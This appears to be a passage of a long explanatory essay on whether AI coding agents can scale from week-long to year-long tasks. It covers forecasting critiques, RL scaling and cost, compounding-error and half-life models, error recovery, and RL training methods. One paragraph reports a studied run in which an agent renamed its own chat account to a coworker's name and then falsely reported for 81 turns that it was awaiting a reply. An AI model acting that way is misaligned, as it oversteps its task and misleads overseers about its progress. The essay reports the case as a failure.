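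Titotal concedes that a formula that eventually breaks down can still be a fair approximation for a few years, but the data available in 2025 couldn't show whether this one was. Titotal fitted a curve of this kind and a different faster-than-exponential curve about equally well to only eleven data points. By 2030, one curve gives an infinite horizon and the other gives a horizon of a few months. Titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story about which data points to trust, and got dates for a superhuman coder that ranged from 2026 to never. Even the forecast's "exponential" option grew faster than exponentially in calendar time, because the simulation also added the speedup from AI research.

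Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They agreed that a widely shared graph didn't represent their model, withdrew one argument for faster-than-exponential growth, and admitted that their choice of formula was fairly arbitrary. But they didn't agree that a forecast should leave out factors without good data, because several important factors have none. Revising the benchmarks-and-gaps model moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder from December 2028 to March 2030. The revised models still gave a 25% to 40% chance of one by the end of 2027, and Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the chance would be above 10% even without any built-in acceleration.

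Titotal's criticism of the model holds up. Lowering the starting point by a factor of a billion or more hardly changes the most likely date, so that date comes from the formula and not from METR's measurements. This doesn't show that the date was wrong, and fitting a straight line on a logarithmic chart also assumes a shape for the trend, though a simpler one.

The doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November 2026 is within the range METR estimated for recent models in January. If each doubling had taken 10% less time than the last, the doubling time would be about two months by now. The measurements are too uncertain to rule out mild acceleration or slowing, but the simplest description is that growth since 2024 has been steady and faster than before.

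### Whether the fast pace was a one-off

Steady progress can still slow if whatever drives it runs out. Progress sped up around the time labs began training reasoning models. At that time, reinforcement learning used so little compute that labs could increase the amount enormously at almost no cost.

Suppose pretraining uses 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning uses 1. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 101 to 110, or about 9%. The next tenfold increase raises it to 200, and the one after that to 1,100, or 5.5 times as much. From then on, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies total compute by nearly ten. A lab can make these large increases with little extra compute only once, while reinforcement learning is still a small share of the total. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, xAI showed a chart suggesting that its reinforcement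 learning compute had already caught up with its pretraining compute.

One forecaster who reasoned this way in early 2026 expected horizons to return to doubling about every seven months in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending. The gains already made would remain. After two years of doubling every three and a half months, horizons would be about ten times as long as if they had doubled every seven.

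The end of easy growth in reinforcement learning compute matters more if each increase improves performance only a little. In October 2025 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, estimated the gains from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. With 100 times as much compute spent on answering (inference), the score rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times as much spent on reinforcement learning, it rose only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% by training alone would take 10,000 times as much training compute. The curve for the next model, o3, was similar, rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

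Ord combined this with estimates of how inference compares with pretraining, and concluded that an advance like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would require about a million times as much reinforcement learning. By his estimate, labs had already made one such increase while at most doubling their total training costs. A second would multiply those total costs by a million, and training Grok 4 on that scale would take five years of the world's electricity production. He thought one more tenfold increase beyond GPT-5 might bring another jump in reasoning, but that scaling would no longer be cheap after that.

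Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that these estimates rest on a few points from charts with no numbers on the compute axis. It also cites a comparison in which a newer training algorithm improved scores more than twice as steeply as a standard one, though at much smaller scale. OpenAI had little reason to use compute efficiently in 2024, when reinforcement learning was a small part of the cost.

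In the discussion under *How well does RL scale*, the forum version of Ord's post, he and a commenter partly attributed the poor returns to models writing longer reasoning as training goes on. In one published run, the average attempt grew steadily from 500 tokens to about 9,000. If attempts lengthen in proportion to the number of training steps, 100 times as much compute allows only ten times as many steps, which would halve the slope. The commenter suggested that labs could limit the length of attempts, and guessed that reinforcement learning would turn out less inefficient than Ord's figures imply. But long projects need long attempts, so a limit would be a drawback for them.

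Ord also doubts that the gains can continue because users have to pay for them again with every answer. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, he compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the earlier model he took to be its base. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the reasoning model scored 34 percentage points higher. Six of those points remained when both models wrote the same amount, and the other 28 came from reasoning up to 30 times as long. On two other benchmarks, longer reasoning accounted for 63% and 92% of the gain.

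Dividing the credit this neatly is hard, because a model learns to use 30 times as much reasoning through reinforcement learning. Epoch AI notes that earlier models couldn't do many of METR's tasks however much inference they were given. Ord accepts that training makes longer reasoning possible. When a commenter pressed him, he said that he did expect progress to slow, but that his main claim was the narrower one that growth in compute would help less than it used to.

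If better results depend on spending ever more per task, METR's trend could describe agents that are too expensive to use. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord divided the cost of a task at a model's 50% horizon by the length of that horizon to get an hourly rate. From a METR chart, he calculated that o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly rates. He called this moderate evidence that unsustainable spending was driving part of the trend, but warned that the chart might overstate the prices of OpenAI's models.

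Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons an agent might use more compute. It might be doing a bigger job, as a builder uses more bricks for a bigger house, or it might be using more compute for the same job. Only the second makes AI more expensive relative to a person, so a larger total bill doesn't by itself show that AI's relative cost has risen.

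*AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting less affordable*, a 2026 analysis of METR's data, finds that the growth in horizons mostly hasn't come from spending more relative to human cost. When recent models succeeded on tasks near their 50% horizon, they did so for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that percentage hadn't risen as horizons grew. Including failed attempts, which could be more expensive, didn't produce an upward trend either. The analysis also recalculated the horizons with a spending limit on every task. The horizons doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether the limit was a thirty-second of the human cost or there was no limit.

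The reply attributes Ord's high rates to his method. A model's 50% horizon depends partly on whether it succeeds at tasks much longer than the horizon, so the budget has to be large enough for those tasks. Ord divided that large budget by the shorter horizon. GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, whereas his method needed a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. The reply used estimated prices and runs with different scaffolds, so the 3% figure is rough. But the doubling time with a spending limit tests Ord's worry much more directly than his chart did, and it is evidence against that worry. Costs also fall after a model comes out. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of capability drops by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

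The slowdown hadn't happened by November 2026 either. If horizons had doubled every seven months after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, they would have reached about 17 or 18 hours by then, less than half the work-week horizon that was reported. In January, Cotra had calculated that the long-run trend would give somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She guessed 24 hours, to allow for the faster recent pace, and gave only a one-in-five chance of more than about 40.

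The forecast slowdown could still come in 2027, and 2026 may have used up the last tenfold increase that Ord allowed for. The leading labs publish too little about their training for outsiders to tell whether reinforcement learning has already caught up with pretraining. If it has, then better algorithms, better training tasks or larger budgets have so far made up for the loss of cheap growth. If it hasn't, their ability to do so is still untested.

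### Whether a year takes skills that a week does not

People who expect smooth progress also argue that long tasks may need few skills that shorter ones don't. An engineer who can be trusted with a week-long project already knows how to plan, test, find the cause of a failure and keep track of unfinished work. A year-long project might mostly require the same skills. AI 2027 suggests that going from a week to a year might be about twice as easy as going from an hour to a week, which is roughly what follows if each doubling of task length is 10% easier than the last. The same reasoning explains several small numbers in the table of gaps. For example, Lifland allowed only 1.4 months for parallel projects because he thought a system that could handle very long tasks in large codebases would already have most of the skills needed.

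Titotal doubts that progress on short tasks carries on smoothly to much longer ones, even for people. An amateur can finish a week-long job with tutorials and copied code, but a year-long job takes someone with years of experience. The step may be harder still for language models, because their training data contains far more worked examples of short tasks than of long ones. People with the relevant skills also succeed less often on METR's longer tasks, so length itself adds some difficulty.

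The disagreement is about how much extra ability each doubling of task length requires. AI 2027 in effect predicts that somewhere beyond a week, where Nguyen and Fithian had no data, the required ability will level off again, as they found it did among short tasks, or at least rise more slowly. Steady exponential growth requires only that each doubling be about as hard as the last and that models keep improving at the present rate.

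Longer tasks can introduce new kinds of difficulty. In the Lua upgrades, for example, an early design decision causes trouble only several requests later. But this already happens within 15 requests, and an agent that learns to anticipate such trouble over days may not need a different skill to do so over months. If so, scores on SWE-Marathon's 400-hour tasks should rise soon after scores on its 40-hour tasks. A long delay would suggest that the longer projects require something agents don't learn from the shorter ones.

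## Do small errors compound until long tasks fail?

Even if a year-long project requires no more skill than a week-long one, it gives an agent many more chances to make mistakes. The AI researcher Yann LeCun used this idea to argue against autoregressive language models, which produce one token at a time, each based on everything before it. One of his slides from March 2023 was titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". He reasoned that each token has some chance of taking the output outside the set of correct answers, and that the output doesn't return once this happens. In posts about the slides, he acknowledged that training could reduce this chance, but not eliminate it.

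### What the arithmetic implies

Suppose each step of a task succeeds with probability p and the agent can never repair an error. All n steps then succeed with probability pⁿ. Setting this to one half and solving for n gives the 50% length:

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

If errors are independent and any single error fails the task, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance on a task of about 693 steps. An agent with 99% accuracy would complete a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts.

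Sinha, Arun and colleagues point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) that the formula also gives grounds for optimism. When errors are rare, the 50% length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would barely show on a benchmark of short tasks, but it makes the tasks an agent can finish ten times as long. Time horizons can therefore grow exponentially even as the gains per step shrink.

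Compounding errors don't by themselves limit how long a task an agent can complete. Under this model, an agent with an even chance of completing a work-week task would need to cut its error rate to a fiftieth to have an even chance at a work-year task. That is demanding, but impossible only if the error rate can't fall that far. LeCun gave a reason to think the rate never reaches zero, which is a much weaker claim than that it can't fall to a fiftieth.

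Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and questions what goes into it: a constant error rate, errors that are independent of each other, and no recovery. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, which Sawtell-Rickson (2025) discusses in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

### Whether agents have a half-life

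Real projects don't divide neatly into steps, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's unit, the time a task takes a person. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of that time. Its success rate then falls like the radioactivity of an isotope, and its 50% horizon h is its half-life:

p = 0.5^(t/h)

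A constant failure rate would explain why an agent that can do one day's work can't reliably do two. If it has a 50% chance of completing one day's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Under this model, the 50% horizon also determines the horizon at every other level of reliability. The 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of it. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, an agent would reach 99% reliability on tasks of a given length about 22 months after reaching 50%.

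The early data fitted Ord's prediction fairly well: a model's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of about 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. Across models, METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reported 80% horizons a quarter to a sixth as long as the 50% ones, somewhat shorter than Ord predicted.

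Claude Opus 4.6 fits much worse. A half-life of 14.5 hours predicts an 80% horizon of 4.7 hours, but METR's early estimate was 1 hour 3 minutes. The two curves also disagree about long tasks:

| Human time | Success with a 14.5-hour half-life | Success on METR's early curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour 3 minutes | 95% | 80% |
| 4.7 hours | 80% | 64% |
| 14.5 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 15% | 37% |
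| 160 hours | 0.05% | 22% |

The last two rows extrapolate beyond METR's longest tasks. With a constant half-life, this agent would almost never finish a month-long project, whereas on METR's curve it would finish about one in five.

One possible explanation is that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, whose extra parameter lets the risk of failure rise or fall over time. The risk appeared to fall for every model, and even faster for the people who did the same tasks. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted this in February 2026 and dropped the assumption of a constant half-life. He also warned that Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, although the 99% horizon is 20 times shorter on Hamilton's. We therefore can't determine from these data how long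 a task an agent can do with 99% reliability.

A mixture of tasks can produce the same pattern even if the risk of failure on each task stays constant. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 100 hours on the other half. Its 50% horizon over the whole set is about 5 hours. Its 80% horizon is about 44 minutes, less than half of what a single 5-hour half-life predicts, because the agent fails many of the harder tasks early on. At 100 hours it still succeeds a quarter of the time, whereas a single 5-hour half-life predicts a success rate of about one in a million.

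Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a general version of this. Any curve of METR's type could come from tasks that each have a constant risk of failure, if its 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was about a fourteenth of the 50% horizon. The same curve could also come from tasks whose risk rises as the agent works, so Hamilton's result doesn't show that agents become less likely to fail over the course of a task.

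Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model attempts the same task repeatedly, its runs usually either all pass or all fail. Random slips that build up over time would produce more mixed results. An agent that fails the same task eight times out of eight probably lacks something the task requires, so making fewer slips might not help it.

The spread in difficulty also makes the 80% horizon hard to define. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss argues that METR overstates this horizon roughly tenfold, because the hardest tasks of a given length pull the average success rate down. For one model, apparently Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, while Moss got about 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty and 5 minutes for a task picked at random. One of METR's authors replied that its method already comes closer to averaging over easy and hard tasks.

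Noise accounts for much of the remaining mismatch. Barry's refit for METR, which counted failures on very short tasks as successes, gave Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of just over 2 hours. That is not far from the 2.9 hours that Ord's model predicts from the refit's 9-hour half-life. Much of the model's apparent failure therefore comes from occasional failures on tasks that should be trivial. Errors in the recorded task lengths also tend to lower the 80% horizon.

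### What a model's own mistakes do to it

Horizon data show only whether a run passed, so testing for compounding requires tasks in which every step has a known answer. Sinha and colleagues built a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge, so the model only has to carry out the steps it is given. The model gets a dictionary that assigns numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. Each turn, it receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

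Seven open models with 4 to 32 billion weights had to answer without reasoning in text. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best had less than a 50% chance of still being correct after 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, so the chance of staying correct dropped faster than in LeCun's formula, where accuracy is constant.

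To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy on turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion weights were almost perfect when the history had no errors, and did worse the more errors it contained. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text plausibly, so a model given a history full of mistakes tends to make more of them. Larger models still had this problem, and asking models to check their answers didn't fully fix it.

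Earlier errors did not reduce the accuracy of Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason in text before answering. On turn 100, these models were as accurate when every earlier answer was wrong as when all were right. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training rewards correct answers rather than continuing the pattern of earlier ones. They also note that the setup removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasoned afresh on each turn. Deleting the earlier history helped models that didn't reason, too.

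Reasoning also greatly increased how many additions a model could do in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage four without reasoning, while its reasoning counterpart R1 managed over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy on the final sum. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would make about one error in 10,000 steps, and Claude about one in 1,900. Adding numbers is much simpler than engineering, and a model can split a sum into parts, so these step counts are a poor guide to how long a software project a model could complete. But the current recipe did lead to much lower error rates on this task.

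Models can still do worse on longer tasks for other reasons. In November 2026, Zhao reported tests of two small open reasoning models on chains of simple calculations, each using the previous result. When the chain had 24 steps, Qwen3-8B got all of them right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step chain, it got all 24 right in only 573 of 800. The other model, gpt-oss-20b, got 48 steps right 31.5 percentage points less often when they were the first half of a 96-step chain.

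The main cause was the longer list of numbers in the prompt, accounting for most of the effect in Qwen3-8B and about half in gpt-oss-20b. Zhao then gave Qwen3-8B the second half of the chain as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate result, and its error rate fell back to that of a short task. Much stronger models may be less sensitive to a list of 48 numbers. Still, the opening of a long task can be harder than the same work done alone, and restarting from a checked result can bring the error rate back down.

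### Why a mistake in code need not be fatal

The assumption that errors are permanent fits a model that writes its answer in one pass and never checks it. A coding agent can run its code, so it doesn't have to notice mistakes unaided. If it misspells a function's name, the compiler or the first test run produces an error message that points to the line. If a change breaks an existing feature, a test that used to pass now fails. The agent can then edit the code or use version control, which stores earlier versions of the project, to return to the last one that worked.

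The formula needs only a small change to allow for this. Let e be the chance of a mistake at each step and r the share of mistakes that the agent repairs. Only the rest do lasting harm, so the 50% length becomes roughly

n = 0.69 / (e × (1 − r))

An agent that makes a mistake in 1% of steps and repairs none has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. If it repairs 90% of its mistakes, it has the same chance on a task of about 690 steps, and if it repairs 99%, about 6,900. Repairing nine out of ten mistakes helps as much as making a tenth as many. As long as some mistakes go unrepaired, the chance of success still falls exponentially with task length, as in LeCun's curve, but the decline may be slow enough not to matter for a project of a given size.

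*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 agent runs, most of them on software engineering or terminal tasks, and used human annotations of where each run first went wrong. In software engineering, 3.0% of the steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed a wrong step. Errors are therefore far from independent and come in clusters, but the clusters usually end, since about 60% of the steps after a wrong one were correct.

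At a 3% chance of a mistake per step, about 57% of 28-step runs, the average length on these software tasks, would contain at least one. Those runs would all fail if every mistake were fatal, but software agents that made mistakes still solved the task 72% of the time, even though they failed to catch the mistake through their own reasoning in 76% of cases. Rahman and colleagues credit failing tests and error messages for these recoveries. In the terminal tasks, agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks, because they had less feedback to help them find and confirm a fix. The tasks themselves also differed, so the whole gap can't be attributed to feedback. The pattern was similar across four scaffolds.

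### Mistakes that no test exposes

Tests catch only the mistakes that somebody wrote a test for. Suppose that in the first week an agent chooses a way of storing data that can't support a feature due in the third month. Its code compiles and every test passes, so it has no reason to reconsider. When the problem appears, the agent can use version control to go back to before the choice, but it would lose nearly all the work done since. The Lua interpreters built around a single kind of number had the same problem on a smaller scale.

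Such a project fails because of a few wrong decisions, not because of small risks spread over thousands of steps. Agents may correct those decisions far less often than they correct misspelled names. An agent could therefore become nearly flawless at individual edits and still improve less on long projects than the formula implies.

The evidence on failed runs fits this picture. The most common single mistake that Rahman and colleagues found was an overall strategy that couldn't solve the task. In 46% of the runs that went wrong, the problem began with a mistake in reasoning or planning. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their first mistake only about one time in seven, and 84.1% of failed runs ended on a step that looked correct. Counting steps can also mislead here, because a correct step may just carry out an earlier bad decision.

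Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original fault typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, information contradicting the error appeared before the run ended, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Returning the agents to their state just before the fault would have been enough to correct it in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again. Most of the 95 runs involved answering questions rather than writing software, and an AI model annotated them, so the percentages may not carry over to coding.

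An agent can also make mistakes that version control can't undo. In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. Instead of looking him up, it renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's files wouldn't have changed the account's name back, because the chat service is outside the project.

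A separate checker might catch some of what tests miss. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, to find the first mistake in each run, and the best succeeded on only 26.8% of the software runs. They then trained a model with just 4 billion weights for the job, and it did better than the large ones. Using it to choose among several attempts at the same task raised success on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of terminal tasks, from 81.8% to 90.2%, eliminating nearly half of the failures. On SWE-bench Verified the gain was smaller, from 75.6% to 78.0%. Making several complete attempts is practical for tasks like these, but much less so for a project of several months. A checker on such a project would have to find a bad decision during the work, early enough that changing it takes little rework.

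## Can reinforcement learning teach work that lasts for days?

An agent that keeps making early decisions it can't easily reverse might learn to make better ones if its training rewarded good decisions and penalised bad ones. Reinforcement learning already teaches agents this way on bugs they can fix in minutes. Sceptics doubt it can do the same for projects that last days, because it gives very little feedback for the amount of work involved.

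### One training step

Many coding agents learn through group-based policy optimisation, which compares several attempts at the same task with each other. The best-known version is GRPO. The developer picks a task, such as the retry bug, and has the model attempt it, say, eight times. The attempts differ because the model chooses each token partly at random. At the end of each attempt, the verifier runs the tests and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails. The training program then turns each reward r into an advantage, which measures how the attempt did compared with the rest of the group:

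A = (r − r̄) / σ

Here r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. If one attempt in eight succeeds, r̄ is 0.125 and σ is 0.33. The successful attempt gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each failed one gets about −0.38. The program then adjusts the model's weights to make every token in the successful attempt more likely and every token in the failed attempts less likely, in proportion to the size of each attempt's advantage. Most versions limit how far a single update can shift these probabilities, and some also change the formula. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* says that Cursor leaves out σ because dividing by it greatly exaggerates trivial differences between equally correct attempts.

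If all eight attempts fail, the average is zero and so is every advantage. The model learns nothing from the task, even if one attempt was a single line away from a fix. It also learns nothing if all eight succeed. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can learn the most from tasks just beyond its reach, but those tasks are also the most likely to produce groups of attempts with no success.

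If the model solves a task 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts has about an 8% chance (1 − 0.99⁸) of containing a success. The model learns nothing from the other 92% of groups, which still use compute. Groups of 64, which Nvidia used, contain a success 47% of the time but use eight times as much compute. If the success rate drops to 0.1%, even a group of 64 contains a success only 6% of the time.

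### Why long attempts teach less

A pass/fail result carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt, and it carries that much only when success and failure are equally likely. At a success rate of 1%, the average is 0.08 bits, because failure is expected. Ord, in his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compared this with pretraining, which offers up to 16 bits per token at first and about 3 bits for most of the run. He guessed that o3 wrote about a million tokens on tasks at the limit of its ability. Training on such tasks would provide less than a millionth of a bit per token, and even less as tasks get longer.

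Long attempts also delay feedback. In the 30 hours that an agent spends on one attempt, the same machine could finish sixty 30-minute attempts, each with its own result. A lab can run thousands of attempts in parallel, but it still has to wait for each one to end. If every update waited for 30-hour attempts, 200 updates would take 250 days, compared with about four days for 30-minute attempts. Labs avoid much of this wait by updating the model while attempts are still running. But a finished attempt then partly reflects the choices of an older version of the model, which can destabilise training. Cursor reduces this mismatch by switching to the newest weights in the middle of an attempt.

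Another problem is credit assignment, which means working out which actions deserve credit or blame for the final result. GRPO doesn't attempt this and instead credits or blames every action in an attempt equally. If an agent spends an hour on a useless search and then an hour on the correct fix, training makes both more likely. If it finds the right cause but makes a typing error in the fix, training discourages the diagnosis too. Over many attempts these errors tend to average out, because useful actions appear in successful attempts more often than useless ones. But in longer attempts each action has less effect on the outcome, so it takes more attempts to detect that effect.

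In October 2025, Karpathy gave the best-known version of this complaint to Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He described reinforcement learning as "sucking supervision through a straw" because the model works for a minute or more, and training then applies a single final score to everything it did. Karpathy said that people review their work after solving a problem and decide which parts went well, but that language models had no equivalent. He still considered reinforcement learning better than the earlier method of imitating people, and expected several major improvements in the algorithms.

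Lambert's doubts, set out in Interconnects in June 2025, were more practical. Training attempts at the time used 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, and the tasks people hoped to train on next would need 1 million to 100 million. Reinforcement learning usually works by letting a model try many similar problems many times, and harder tasks allow fewer tries. OpenAI said it had trained Deep Research, a product that searches the web at length and writes a report, on tasks that involved a browser and Python, using the same methods as for o1. Lambert concluded that this training had probably made the individual steps more reliable, and that the long behaviour came from prompting the model and letting it run for longer. If so, OpenAI had avoided long-range credit assignment without solving it.

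Finally, long tasks are expensive to train on. Each one needs a working environment and a verifier that can judge a whole project, and the lab also has to pay for the model's attempts. Recent models needed 3% of the human cost for METR's tasks. At that rate, one attempt at a project worth $8,000 of a programmer's time would cost about $240, and a single update using 64 attempts at that project would cost about $15,000. The 3% is based on public prices, and a lab pays less than those, but it also needs thousands of tasks.

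### What the count of bits leaves out

Reinforcement learning often produces large gains in language models within a few hundred updates, and sometimes within ten, even though it provides so few bits of information that it might be expected to hardly work at all. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post whose author calls it speculative, suggests that the relevance of those bits explains the gains. Pretraining provides far more bits, but they are about predicting the next token in all kinds of text, and few have much to do with fixing software. The one bit from a test suite is about exactly what the developer wants. The post also notes that a model improves less by learning to imitate its own successful attempts token by token than by reinforcement learning, even though imitation provides a signal at every token.

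Ord made some of the same concessions. His figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and he accepted that a bit of information about success may be worth more than a bit about the wording of a forum comment. He guessed that reinforcement learning would make models very good at whatever they trained on but improve other skills less than pretraining did. This limitation matters less for coding, which labs train on heavily, than for the parts of a project that no verifier checks.

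The blog post's explanation also implies that a few well-aimed bits of information are enough only if the model is already close to succeeding. Developers therefore increasingly rely on mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning in which the model learns to predict examples of the kind of work it will be rewarded for. Mid-training can raise a success rate from almost zero to high enough that groups of attempts regularly contain a success. For projects that last weeks, someone first has to find or produce the examples, and records of how an engineer worked through such a project are much rarer than finished code.

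The record since 2025 also counts against the strongest form of the sceptics' argument. Ord's essay used o3's horizon of about an hour and a half. By November 2026, the best horizon was about a work week, or roughly 27 times as long. If labs had trained on tasks at the limit of their models' abilities, the feedback per hour would have fallen by a similar factor and progress should have slowed, but it didn't. Labs may have trained mostly on shorter tasks and the skills carried over, as Lambert suspected. In that case, they didn't need week-long training attempts to get week-long horizons. Labs don't publish enough about their training to show whether they did this.

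Karpathy's assessment changed too. He had called reinforcement learning terrible, but six months later, in an April 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that OpenAI's best Codex model could work for an hour and coherently restructure an entire codebase. "This part really works", he added. He credited the verifiable rewards used in reinforcement learning, and also the value of coding to businesses, which leads labs to put most of their effort there. An hour of agent time is still far short of days.

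### Building up from short problems

One way to deal with the shortage of successes is to start with tasks the model can already do and gradually lengthen them. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) built long problems by chaining short ones from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions. In one example, Weng earns $10 by babysitting for 50 minutes at $12 an hour. Betty wants a wallet that costs ten times what Weng earned, and after some gifts she is $5 short. James then uses that 5 as the number of pages in each letter he writes to two friends twice a week, for a total of 1,040 pages a year. The model gets all the questions at once, and the verifier checks only the last number.

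Motwani and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion weights in stages, first on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five. They compared this curriculum with training on chains of five from the start, using the same compute. The table shows the percentage of test chains each version solved.

| Problems in the chain | Before training | Trained only on chains of five | Trained on the curriculum |
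|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.8 | 82.7 | 86.0 |
| 2 | 35.1 | 43.4 | 58.5 |
| 3 | 20.1 | 20.4 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 6.7 | 3.2 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 9.8 |
| 8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 |

Training only on the longest chains made the model slightly worse at them, because it hardly ever earned a reward. The curriculum nearly tripled the model's success rate on chains of five. With it, the model also solved some chains of eight, which were longer than any it had trained on. The curriculum also improved performance on harder mathematics, raising accuracy on AIME 2024 from 5.1% to 10.5%. Ordinary training on single GSM8K problems raised it to 6.9%.

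The first column also shows that chaining problems takes a separate skill, which is keeping track of earlier results and using them in the right place. If solving each problem were the only difficulty, a model that solves 82.8% of single problems would solve about 69% of pairs, but it solved 35%. Training on single problems barely improved this skill.

Motwani and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model of training, that a curriculum greatly reduces the number of attempts needed. Suppose a task has ten stages and an untrained model gets each right half the time. It completes the task once in 1,024 attempts on average, and each further stage doubles that number. A curriculum adds the tenth stage only once the model has nearly mastered the first nine, so almost half of the attempts succeed from the start. The number of attempts needed for training therefore grows polynomially rather than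 exponentially with the number of stages. The proof assumes that the model doesn't forget earlier stages and that each stage teaches something the others don't.

This removes most of the difficulty for chained arithmetic, but for software much of the difficulty shifts to building the curriculum. Someone has to supply projects that take two days, then four, then eight, each with a verifier and each close enough to the last that the model sometimes succeeds. Combining unrelated bug fixes into one long task wouldn't be enough. In the GSM8K chains, the prompt lists every step, and a right answer to one step never makes the next one harder. In a software project, an engineer has to decide what the steps are, and code that does the first job correctly can make the fourth harder.

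### Rewards along the way

A developer can also give the model feedback before the attempt is over. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this with the tests that a coding task already contains. Some are tests that the fix should make pass, and others are tests that it mustn't break. Normally the verifier runs them only once and reduces the results to a pass or a fail. SWE-MILE copies each change the agent makes to a second, isolated machine and runs the tests there while the agent keeps working. This adds only about two seconds to an attempt.

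After each action, the program calculates the share of the originally failing tests that now pass and subtracts a penalty if any working test has broken. The action's credit is the change in this score, multiplied by 0.2. If a bug has four failing tests and an edit fixes two of them, the edit gets a credit of 0.1. If it also breaks one of 100 working tests, the credit falls to 0.079. The agent gets a smaller credit for opening files that the correct solution changes, and earlier actions get part of the credit for later progress. The program adds these credits to an advantage based on the final result. When every attempt in a group fails, that advantage is zero, but the agent can still learn from an attempt that fixed half the tests.

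Cui and colleagues compared SWE-MILE with GRPO and SWE-TRACE. GRPO uses only the final result, while SWE-TRACE also has a language model grade each attempt against a rubric, a list of criteria written for the task. In the last two benchmarks, the agent must write a whole repository instead of changing existing code. All scores are averages over four attempts.

| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | SWE-TRACE | SWE-MILE |
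|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 53.6 | 58.2 | 60.5 | 63.8 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 30.8 | 33.9 | 36.6 | 39.3 |
| Doc2Repo | 48.4 | 51.3 | 51.9 | 54.7 |
| NL2Repo-Bench | 25.7 | 28.0 | 30.9 | 33.1 |

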